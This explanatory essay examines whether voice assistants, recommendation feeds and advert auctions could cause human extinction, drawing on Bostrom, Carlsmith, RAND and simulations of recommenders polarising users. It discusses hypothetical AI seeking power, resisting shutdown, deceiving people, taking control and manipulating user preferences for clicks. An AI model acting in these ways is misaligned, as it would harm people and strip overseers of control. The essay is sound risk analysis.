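# Could the AI behind voice assistants and recommendation engines lead to human extinction?

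## What are these systems, and what does "lead to extinction" mean?

Voice assistants, recommendation engines and advert-targeting systems are among the most widely used kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri, carries out spoken requests, such as setting a timer. A recommender chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as films on Netflix, videos on YouTube or posts on X. An advert-targeting system decides which advert fills a space on a screen. Human extinction is the death of every human being. A small field of research has studied what might cause it since the early 2000s. AI is one of the field's main concerns, but most of its work on AI is about machines far more capable than a film recommender.

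The question arises partly because very different systems are all called "AI". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that helped to found the study of existential risk, lists a "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might come to a sudden end. In the paper's example, people give a mathematical problem to a machine far more intelligent than they are, and it kills them by turning the whole solar system into a calculator to solve the problem. A program that suggests films is also called "AI", and public warnings rarely distinguish between the two. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which many leading researchers signed, refers only to "AI", as did the public dispute of autumn 2026 over whether AI could destroy humanity. A smart speaker's owner who reads such a warning can reasonably ask whether it applies to the speaker.

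### How a command-style voice assistant works

The classic voice assistant is a chain of small programs, each with one job. (Amazon and Apple have since moved Alexa and Siri towards language models, which work differently.)

The first program waits for the wake word, "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Apple has published how its version works. The microphone measures the sound wave 16,000 times a second, and software cuts the result into slices of about a hundredth of a second. A neural network, which is a program that has learned patterns from many examples, takes about twenty slices at a time and estimates which of about twenty speech sounds they contain. The software then combines these estimates into a score for how well the recent sounds match "Hey Siri" in the right order. If the score passes a threshold, the phone's main processor repeats the test with a larger network, and then Apple's servers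 check the words. If the phrase was something similar, such as "Hey Seriously", the server cancels the request. Apple's engineers choose the threshold to balance false triggers, such as those from a television, against missed phrases that the owner has to repeat.

After the wake word, a speech recogniser turns the rest of the sentence into text, and a language-understanding program works out what the speaker wants. Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills* gives the example "Alexa, ask History Buff what happened on June third." History Buff is a "skill", Amazon's word for an Alexa app. The program matches the sentence to an "intent", one of the actions the skill offers, which here is looking up a date in history. It then fills a "slot", or blank, in the intent with "June third".

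Before this matching can happen, the developer of a skill lists its intents, along with phrases that people are likely to use for each, as Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* explains. Amazon then trains a model on those phrases. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) compares the result of the matching to a function call in ordinary software, where the intent is the function and the slots are its parameters. Alexa sends the intent and slots to the developer's server, which runs the code the developer wrote for that intent and returns text. A speech synthesiser then reads the text aloud.

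Alexa can play audiobooks, order food, control smart-home devices and give information such as weather and traffic, according to *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020), a paper on security flaws in Alexa skills. Kumar and colleagues report that developers had added more than 25,000 skills by November 2017. The assistant still cannot carry out a request unless somebody has written code for it. Its objective (the quantity that engineers train or program a system to make as large as possible) is just as limited. Engineers train the recogniser to get the words right and the language program to get the intent right, and they give no part of the system a goal beyond that. The harm from a misheard command therefore depends on what the owner has connected, and a front-door lock is riskier to connect than a lamp.

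### How a recommender works

Netflix, Amazon and social media feeds all use the same class of program to choose which films, products and posts to show. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes the common design. A fast, rough search first cuts the whole stock of items down to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, as measured by activity such as clicks, replies and watch time. The program sorts the candidates by that prediction, makes some adjustments (for example, so that one prolific author does not fill the screen) and shows the top of the list.

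The prediction is based mainly on how people similar to this user responded to similar items in the past, and there is a lot of this data. The Knight Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped.

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, is the easiest case to examine, because the company began releasing the code for its current "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The notes that X (2026) published with the code describe two sources of candidates. One is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search through everybody else's posts: the system represents the user's history as one list of numbers and each post as another, and retrieves the posts whose numbers fit the user's best. A ranking model then estimates the probability of each of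 a range of actions, including liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. The last step is a weighted sum:

Each action, such as a like or a reply, adds its weight multiplied by its probability to the score.

Actions that suggest the user is glad to see the post have positive weights, and actions such as blocking or reporting have negative ones. X released its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's (2026) article in the Russian technology press, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report.

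Two invented posts show how the sum behaves, using only three of the sixty or so actions. The first is a holiday photo. The model predicts a 10% chance that this user will like it, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. The second is a political jibe, with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same chance of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.023, or about 0.147, and ranks above the photo even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the chance of a report rises to 0.05%, the jibe's score drops to 0.053, below the photo's. As JOPR points out, the weights multiply the predicted behaviour of one viewer, and the formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already had. Some readers of the code missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided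 by 0.5 is 468.

In this design, machine learning produces the probabilities, but people choose the weights and keep changing them. According to Mick's reading of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, while the penalty for tapping "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

The weighted sum is the recommender's objective, but other companies use different ones. Facebook's is a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube's is expected watch time. Netflix began by predicting how many stars a viewer would give a film. The companies' real goals are broader, such as advertising income and users who come back next year, but the Knight Institute's essay explains why they optimize for engagement in practice. Nobody has a good way to trace how a single recommendation affects whether the user is still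 around in a year, while a click gives immediate feedback. Outside evidence supports this for X, at least. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported by 404 Media (2026), found that X's feed put engagement above everything else.

A recommender only selects and orders the items on a screen. It does not write the posts or film the videos, and it has no controls outside the app. It is also poor at predicting what any one person will do. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are recommended, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Its predictions are much more dependable across millions of users, and those users can do things the recommender cannot, such as vote, riot, refuse a vaccine or run a government. A recommender can seriously affect the world only by influencing what its users do.

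### How an advert auction works

Most online adverts reach the screen through an auction that takes a fraction of a second while the page loads. In the common pay-per-click form, each advertiser states in advance how much it will pay if somebody clicks. The highest bid does not automatically win, because an advert that nobody clicks earns the seller nothing. The system therefore predicts how likely this person is to click on each advert, and multiplies:

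Value of one showing = bid per click × predicted click rate.

Suppose a law firm bids $2.00 per click and the system predicts that 1% of people like this user will click. Showing the advert is worth 2 cents on average. A shoe shop bids only $0.50, but its predicted click rate is 5%, so showing its advert is worth 2.5 cents and the shoe shop wins. In many auctions, it pays only the lowest price that would have matched the runner-up. Here that is 40 cents a click, since 5% of 40 cents is 2 cents.

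The AI in this process is the click predictor, and the rest is arithmetic and billing. The system's objective is expected income per showing, and it controls only which advert a person sees and what the advertiser pays. It can still do this narrow job in a way nobody would have asked for. The Knight Institute's essay mentions the adverts with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus that used to puzzle readers of news sites. Click rates are so low that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the advert as a success, without accounting for the people who leave the page in disgust.

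### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and agents

All three systems are narrow AI, meaning each was built or trained for one kind of task. X's ranking model can estimate the chance that someone will reply to a post, but it cannot translate or answer the post. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build the same model into many products. It is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained on enormous amounts of text.

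Whether a system counts as narrow AI depends on what it can do, and the type of software underneath is a poor guide. X's engineers adapted their ranking model from the code of Grok-1, a large language model made by xAI. The ranking model uses Grok-1's architecture for a different task, predicting whether users will like, reply to or report a post, so it is still narrow AI.

Systems also differ in how independently they work. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. Bostrom's solar-system calculator is an extreme example, since it will take any steps that serve its goal, including ones nobody listed in advance. The command-style assistant is close to the opposite. It gets one request, runs one action from its menu and stops. A recommender is harder to classify. It makes choices constantly, but if it picks each item only for the next click,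 those choices do not form a plan. They might form one if its engineers have trained it to maximise clicks over the coming months.

Researchers who warn about extinction from AI usually have a capable agent in mind. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) observe that many published scenarios assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least human-level ability in every area. They do not dismiss those scenarios, but they object that the discussion leaves out the weaker systems already in use, and that researchers who study the everyday harms of those systems rarely ask whether the harms could threaten humanity's survival.

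### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is a strict standard. A plague that killed 99% of people would leave more than 80 million alive, about the population of Germany, so it would not count as extinction. Most of the research therefore uses a broader concept.

Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom wrote that it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because the damage would not be permanent and humanity could eventually recover.

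Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in *The precipice* (2020), which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody can recover, and a dystopia from which nobody can escape. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the last two. In the first, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors and all their descendants live as foragers. In the second, a totalitarian government takes over the world and never loses power.

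These definitions cover more than extinction, but they may leave out one unusual case of it. If every human died and a flourishing civilisation of our successors carried on, humans would be extinct, but Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth and might not count this. Ord's might not either. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes him explaining that "humanity" isn't meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. Philosophers still disagree about the details, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the competing definitions, including those based on loss of potential and loss of expected value. For feeds and assistants, the difference between extinction and collapse matters more. An argument that recommenders wear down a society's institutions might show that they could cause collapse, but it would need several more steps to show that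 they could cause extinction.

An existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Such a war need not end civilisation, but it could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. Ord told Fitch that if we could rule out a great-power war over the coming century, perhaps a tenth of all existential risk would disappear. Ord sees climate change in a similar way. He finds it hard to imagine even severe warming killing everybody, and worries more that a century of quarrels over it would leave countries less able to deal with anything else.

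The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, a short encyclopedia entry, calls anything that lowers the probability of a catastrophe an "existential security factor". The same technology could be both a risk factor and a security factor, which makes its net effect hard to work out.

### Three meanings of "lead to"

Saying that a system could "lead to" extinction can mean that it could cause extinction, make extinction more likely, or be an early form of something that might cause it. People easily confuse these meanings, and each needs different evidence.

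Bostrom's calculator causes extinction because its own actions kill everyone, and without it everyone would have lived. To show that a recommender or a voice assistant could do the same, someone would have to explain how a program that can sort videos or switch on lamps could end up killing eight billion people. That explanation depends heavily on what the system can act on.

Suppose that during a tense week between two nuclear powers, a false report of a missile launch appears on a social network. A ranking formula that rewards replies shows it to millions of people within the hour, the pressure on both governments rises, and one of them fires. The feed made the deaths more likely, but it did not cause them in the way the calculator did, because leaders gave the order and missiles killed the people. Allan Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, two scholars of AI governance whose work Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen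 draw on, call this kind of danger structural risk, meaning that the harm comes from how a technology changes its surroundings, without a fault in the machine or a malicious user.

To assess a claim that something raises existential risk, we need to know how much it raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that social media feeds raised the chance of a great-power war by a tenth. If Ord is right that such wars account for about a tenth of existential risk, the feeds would raise the total by a tenth of a tenth, or about 1%. Nobody has measured how much feeds affect the chance of war, and Ord's figure is one philosopher's rough judgement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper hypothesises that already documented effects of AI act as existential risk factors, and it traces the paths by which they could. It does not estimate how strong any path is, and it deliberately leaves the benefits of AI mostly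 aside, so it cannot settle whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

YouTube's old recommender is an example of an early form of this danger. Until 2012 it ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Video makers responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and clickbait filled the site until the company switched to watch time. The system had done well on its objective, but the objective was a bad match for what its owners wanted. Bostrom's calculator has the same fault and enormously more power. Calling the recommender an early form of the danger means that it resembles the danger, which can be tested by asking whether the fault would survive in a far more capable system. It does not mean that the recommender is part of any chain of events that ends in extinction. If every company switched off its recommender, the danger from a future superintelligence would be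 about the same, and researchers would have one fewer place to study the problem while it is still small.

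## Could one of these systems cause human extinction on its own?

Killing every human being would be difficult even for something that set out to do it. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would also have to happen too fast for people to understand it and respond. Past disasters have fallen far short of this. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but the survivors' descendants live there today.

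RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction and published its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They worked out how an AI might kill everyone using each of three dangers commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

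The team found nuclear weapons to be the least likely method. Even if an AI could launch all of the 12,000 or more warheads in the world's nine arsenals, there would be too few to hit everyone directly or irradiate all the farmland. If the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would still send up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team expected some people to survive the nuclear winter and eventually repopulate the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as concluding that its authors "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints".

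In the team's analysis, a pathogen came closer to causing extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100%, and that an AI could spread them around the world very quickly. However, communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them while the people who run power stations and data centres were dying too. According to The Sociable, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

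The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. The team concluded that carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere cool enough to live. The team called this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what an AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run a large chemical industry to make the gases and hide it from every government that monitors the air.

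From these scenarios, the team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had all four of these: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help and do not notice, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

A film recommender has none of them. A social media feed might have a little of the third, since what it shows can affect what people believe, and a voice assistant connected to a door lock has a very small amount of the second. All of these systems run in data centres that need electricity, spare parts and engineers, so a feed that somehow began killing people on a large scale would go offline long before humanity was extinct.

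The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, objected to RAND's analysis in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that a future AI need not limit itself to three methods that human researchers thought of, and that it would not have to kill everyone to win. When German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could bring about extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. This is a fair criticism, because it removes most of the difficulty of killing isolated survivors. The question about a feed or a smart speaker then becomes whether it could take control of people, which would require it to plan and to understand its own situation.

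### How an AI could be lethal without malice

RAND's team assumed an AI with the objective of causing extinction and did not ask how it might acquire that objective. The usual answer is that an AI could cause extinction without aiming to. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose designers mistakenly make paperclip production its top goal. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, which leaves people without the planet they need, even though it has no hostility toward them.

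Bostrom later set out the reasoning behind this story in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is staying in operation, because an agent can do more for a future goal if it still exists. Another is preventing people from altering its goals, because an agent whose goals change will no longer work towards its present ones.

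Resources belong on the list as well. All computation and physical action takes space, matter and energy, so an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it has more of them. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, fit the pieces together as a numbered argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. It is possible to build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and we may not be able to control it.
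2. Its intelligence does not guarantee that its goals match ours.
3. Whatever its goals are, it is likely to pursue intermediate goals that conflict with our interests, such as taking resources we need.
4. So it is possible to build an AI that threatens our existence.

The argument does not require the AI to hate people or be conscious. Vold and Harris quote Stephen Hawking, who compared the AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. They also describe an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to make the oceans less acidic does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Vermeer writes that none of RAND's three scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios do not cover a case like Russell's, where the deaths are a side effect of something the machine did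 on purpose.

Chorost, one of the critics Vold and Harris discuss, argued that by the time an AI could imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, it would know that doing so was wrong. The standard reply, the orthogonality thesis, is that an AI might know that people object and still have no goal that takes their objections into account. Vold and Harris accept that the danger is possible but consider it very improbable. They think the risk depends on what an advanced AI would be motivated to do and how directly it could change the physical world, and they complain about the lack of convincing examples.

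If goals and intelligence are independent, a recommender's harmless-sounding objective doesn't show that it is safe. "Get more clicks" is no safer than "make more paperclips", because a sufficiently capable agent could write software that clicks and would then no longer need human users. The safety of an ordinary feed therefore has to come from its limited abilities.

### Testing the three systems

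In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concentrates on systems that meet three conditions. The first is advanced capability, which means the system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of an objective, using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means its model is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off, and would use the answer in its plans.

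A thermostat does not plan at all. Other machines can meet one condition but not the rest. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plans its moves but models only the game. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars are similar. They plan routes and predict traffic, but their models are too limited to represent anything about power.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
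|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor in a feed | Arguable: it predicts clicks on a scale no person could match | One step at most: the feed shows the posts with the best predicted response | No: it models only users, posts and reactions |
| Advert auction | No: it multiplies bids by predicted click rates | One step at most: it picks the most valuable advert | No: it models only adverts, bids and clicks |
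| Command-style assistant | No: it recognises speech and matches it to a listed request | No: it runs code that a developer wrote | No: it models only sounds, words and requests |

The entry for the click predictor's capability is arguable because Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks includes persuasion, and choosing what hundreds of millions of people see is related to persuasion. But predicting that someone will reply to a political jibe is very different from changing that person's vote.

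On a loose reading of Carlsmith's definition, a recommendation feed could count as a planner. Under that definition, a planner uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes and selects the action whose outcome rates highest, and a plan can consist of a single action. A feed models how a user will react to each post and selects the posts with the best predicted reactions, which could be called a one-step plan. Carlsmith admits that concepts in this area are muddy and could mislead, so it would be unwise to argue that a feed is safe because it does not "really" plan.

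It is much clearer that all three systems lack strategic awareness. The feed's model covers users, posts and a few dozen kinds of reaction, and it has no way to represent a power station, an army or the company that owns it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a related condition, that the AI is aware of being an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. All three systems also fail this condition.

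### Why a feed does not resist the off switch

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it makes mistakes so hard to correct. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it does not resist when people intervene. Carlsmith's example is an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. Town B may suffer badly, but the AI does not try to keep control of the grid, so engineers can take over, and the fault does not threaten humanity's future.

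A click predictor is even easier to stop. Suppose X's engineers plan to turn off their ranking model on Friday. On Thursday the model receives the same kinds of input as always, a record of what a user has done and some candidate posts. It returns a set of probabilities for each post, and the calculation ends. The shutdown plan isn't part of the input. If an engineer announces the shutdown on X, the model estimates how likely each user is to like or reply to the announcement, just as it would for a holiday photo. The feed might promote posts that campaign against the shutdown if users were likely to engage with them, but it would promote posts in favour of the shutdown for the same reason.

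Training does not give the model a motive to survive either. Engineers show it past examples, compare its predictions with what users did, and adjust it to reduce the errors. Whether the model keeps running afterward does not affect how accurate its predictions were, so a model that protected itself would not get a better score at any stage of training.

AI systems sometimes learn to take control of resources even when they aren't directly rewarded for it. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and they learned to shut the seekers out with the blocks. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside with them. The blocks and ramps were resources in the sense of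 Bostrom's argument, and the programs learned to control them because they could move objects and because an early move could lead to a reward later in the game. A model that scores posts for the next click cannot move anything, and nothing it does now earns it a reward later. This reasoning applies less clearly to recommenders that choose items for their effect over many steps.

Short-term objectives are not a complete protection, because, as Carlsmith warns, an extremely capable system could do a lot of damage in a short time. But that warning concerns systems that can act, and a click predictor only outputs a list of numbers. There is also a case that much more powerful models trained in a similar way would be safe. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* considers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It argues that even a very advanced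 model trained to imitate humans would very likely not gain total control over humanity, partly because no human ever has. Click predictors do not imitate anyone, so this argument does not apply to them directly, but they are far weaker than the models the essay discusses.

The command-style assistant is simpler still. Carlsmith quotes Russell on why a robot might object to being switched off: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that understood this would have a reason to keep people away from its off switch. A smart speaker also fails at its task if you unplug it while it is timing an egg, but it has no model of how being unplugged affects the timer, so it has no reason to resist. Assistants that can act as agents raise different questions.

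### When people supply the plan

A system that cannot plan could still be dangerous if a person did the planning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), written after Anthropic researchers warned publicly about extinction in September 2026, lists two broad paths that worry experts: humans losing control of a very powerful AI, and humans using it as a weapon.

Home devices would be a poor means of causing human extinction. Suppose a hostile government took over every smart speaker, thermostat and door lock in the world. It could lock people out of their houses, turn off the heating in winter, or switch on millions of heaters at once and perhaps black out part of the power grid. Some people would die, particularly those who depend on medical equipment. The damage would resemble that of a severe storm or a long power cut, repeated in many places. Owners would unplug the devices, and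 engineers would restore the grid. Most of the world's people have no such devices at home, and Vold and Harris note that a threat can cause extinction directly only if it can reach everyone.

Other kinds of narrow AI are more worrying. Vold and Harris, drawing on Russell, argue that even a narrow system could pose an existential risk if it can affect the world directly and its field is critical enough, such as military decision-making. Carlsmith thinks that a specialised system could be very dangerous if it were skilled at hacking into computers and copying itself, or at the science needed to design a new virus. Carlsmith has in mind systems that also plan and understand their situation, but a system directed by a human might be dangerous without those abilities.

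A program that could only predict how contagious and deadly a virus with a given genetic sequence would be would have no plans and no awareness that it exists, so it would fail two of Carlsmith's three conditions as clearly as a click predictor does. Giving it to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks and tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, could still be terrible. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the cult hoped to wipe out everyone except its few thousand members.

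Researchers disagree about how likely an engineered organism is to kill everyone. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Snyder-Beattie and Millett judged the probability extremely low in 2017 but did not rule it out, while Ord put the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the most plausible route to extinction may be one or more pathogens in combination with other causes. Engineered organisms may also be more dangerous than anything in nature. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life, because such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. RAND's team found that an attacker with a good design would still have to produce the organism, release it and deal with the communities that hid.

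Even a perfect recommender on Netflix would only choose, from a catalogue of films, the one each viewer would most enjoy tonight. A perfect version of the virus program would give its user the design for the worst disease that biology permits. An engineer could apply learning methods similar to the recommender's to genetic data, but that would produce a different system, and its danger would come from what it had learned about viruses.

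A social media feed is less reassuring than a film service because it can show anything that people post. Carlsmith's list of dangerous specialists includes a system skilled enough at social manipulation to swing an election. A ranking model that predicts clicks and replies does not measure users' beliefs and does not need to be trained to change them. It could still change them by accident, and a feed whose objective covers months of activity might score better if it made its users easier to please.

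## Does a recommender have an incentive to change the people it serves?

A program that earns a reward for every click can get more clicks by finding out what people like and showing it to them, or by changing what they like. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, that social media algorithms change what people like.

Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* reprints much of the passage. Russell accepts that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", but points out that they directly influence billions of people. Companies typically design them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. An algorithm can show people what they already like, but Russell thinks it can get more clicks if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable",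 because it can then pick items that the user is very likely to click. It is hard to think of articles that a die-hard centrist would reliably click, he suggests. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes a passage from Russell's book in which he says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. Russell then asks the reader to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do.

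The passage contains a factual claim about the feeds of 2019 and a warning about machines that did not yet exist. The warning is part of Russell's general case against giving machines fixed goals. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains his argument that nobody can write down every goal and exception that matters to people, so any fixed objective leaves something out, and a more intelligent machine will pursue the faulty objective more ruthlessly and try to stop us from switching it off. The warning could be right even if social media had never changed anybody's politics, and feeds might be making people more extreme for reasons unrelated to Russell's mechanism.

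Predictability alone does not make a user profitable, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but brings in no revenue. The profitable user reliably clicks on something the feed can supply, and extreme opinions help only if they make users do that.

A click predictor doesn't want anything, but it can still have an incentive in the sense used in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). In that sense, a system has an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would raise the system's score, whether or not the system finds the behaviour.

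### A worked example over ten rounds

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item at a time. The user's state is everything about them that affects their clicks, such as their interests, opinions and mood. The probability that they click on an item depends on both the item and their current state. Seeing the item may then change their state. The recommender never observes the state directly and has to guess it from the clicks.

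A myopic recommender picks the item with the highest chance of a click in this round. A recommender with long-horizon optimisation picks the item with the highest total:

An item's value is the chance that the user clicks on it now plus the number of clicks expected in all later rounds, given the state the item leaves the user in.

The incentive Russell describes comes entirely from the last part of that formula. A myopic recommender can also change its users, but it isn't rewarded for doing so.

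In an example with invented numbers, a recommender shows a user one item in each of ten rounds, and each item is either neutral or provocative. The user clicks on a neutral item with probability 0.5, so ten neutral items earn 5.0 clicks on average. The user clicks on the first provocative item with probability only 0.4, but seeing it is certain to shift their preferences, so they click on later ones with probability 0.8. Ten provocative items therefore earn an average of 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 clicks. The myopic recommender considers only the current round, so it always shows the neutral item. The long-horizon recommender considers all ten rounds, so it shows provocative items, accepting 0.1 fewer expected clicks in the first round because the user will click more often afterwards.

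In reality, no single item is certain to change anyone. Suppose the recommender tries the provocative item once and goes back to neutral items if the person doesn't change. The recommender loses 0.1 of a click by trying. If the person does change, it gains 0.3 of a click in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 2.7 in total. The recommender therefore gains clicks on average when the chance of a change is more than 0.1 ÷ 2.7, or about 3.7%.

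That threshold depends heavily on how many rounds the system is optimized over. The chance of a shift would have to exceed one in three with two rounds, but only one in 300 with a hundred. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less, which raises the threshold. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, built an experimental music recommender in which the reward at each step counts for 90% as much as the reward at the step before. With that discount, the ten-round threshold rises to about 6%.

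So it is easy to construct an example in which a recommender has an incentive to change a user, and a small chance of success can be enough. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a real item ever shifts a real user this much, or whether a learning program would discover the strategy.

### What happens in simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a program could discover an incentive to change its users. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to more total reward. The program recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. One of the five simulated users, "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking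 a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

The researchers also added a polarisation rule, under which seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own. This greatly simplifies a finding from research on real social media users, that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions. The researchers capped every click probability at 75% so that nobody would end up clicking on everything.

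The program learned a three-phase routine for each left- or right-leaning user. With a left-leaning user, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the person's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked but which pushed them further left. For the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles and collected the clicks. It swapped left-wing and right-wing articles for right-leaning users, and it used the same phases on users who were not in its training. It showed the centrist, whom it could not polarise, what that user liked.

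The routine gains more clicks than it loses overall. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article loses about 0.3 clicks on average, since they would have clicked on a left-wing article 40% of the time and click on this one 10% of the time. But if the user reaches the 75% cap, every left-wing article afterwards gets 0.35 more clicks on average than it would have at the start.

The researchers deliberately built the polarisation rule into the program's environment. They call that environment "highly abstracted" and say it tells us little about what would happen on a real platform. They also tested a cruder method, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising routine even though a more innocent one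 was nearly as good. But it also suggests that manipulation added little reward, even in an environment built to reward it.

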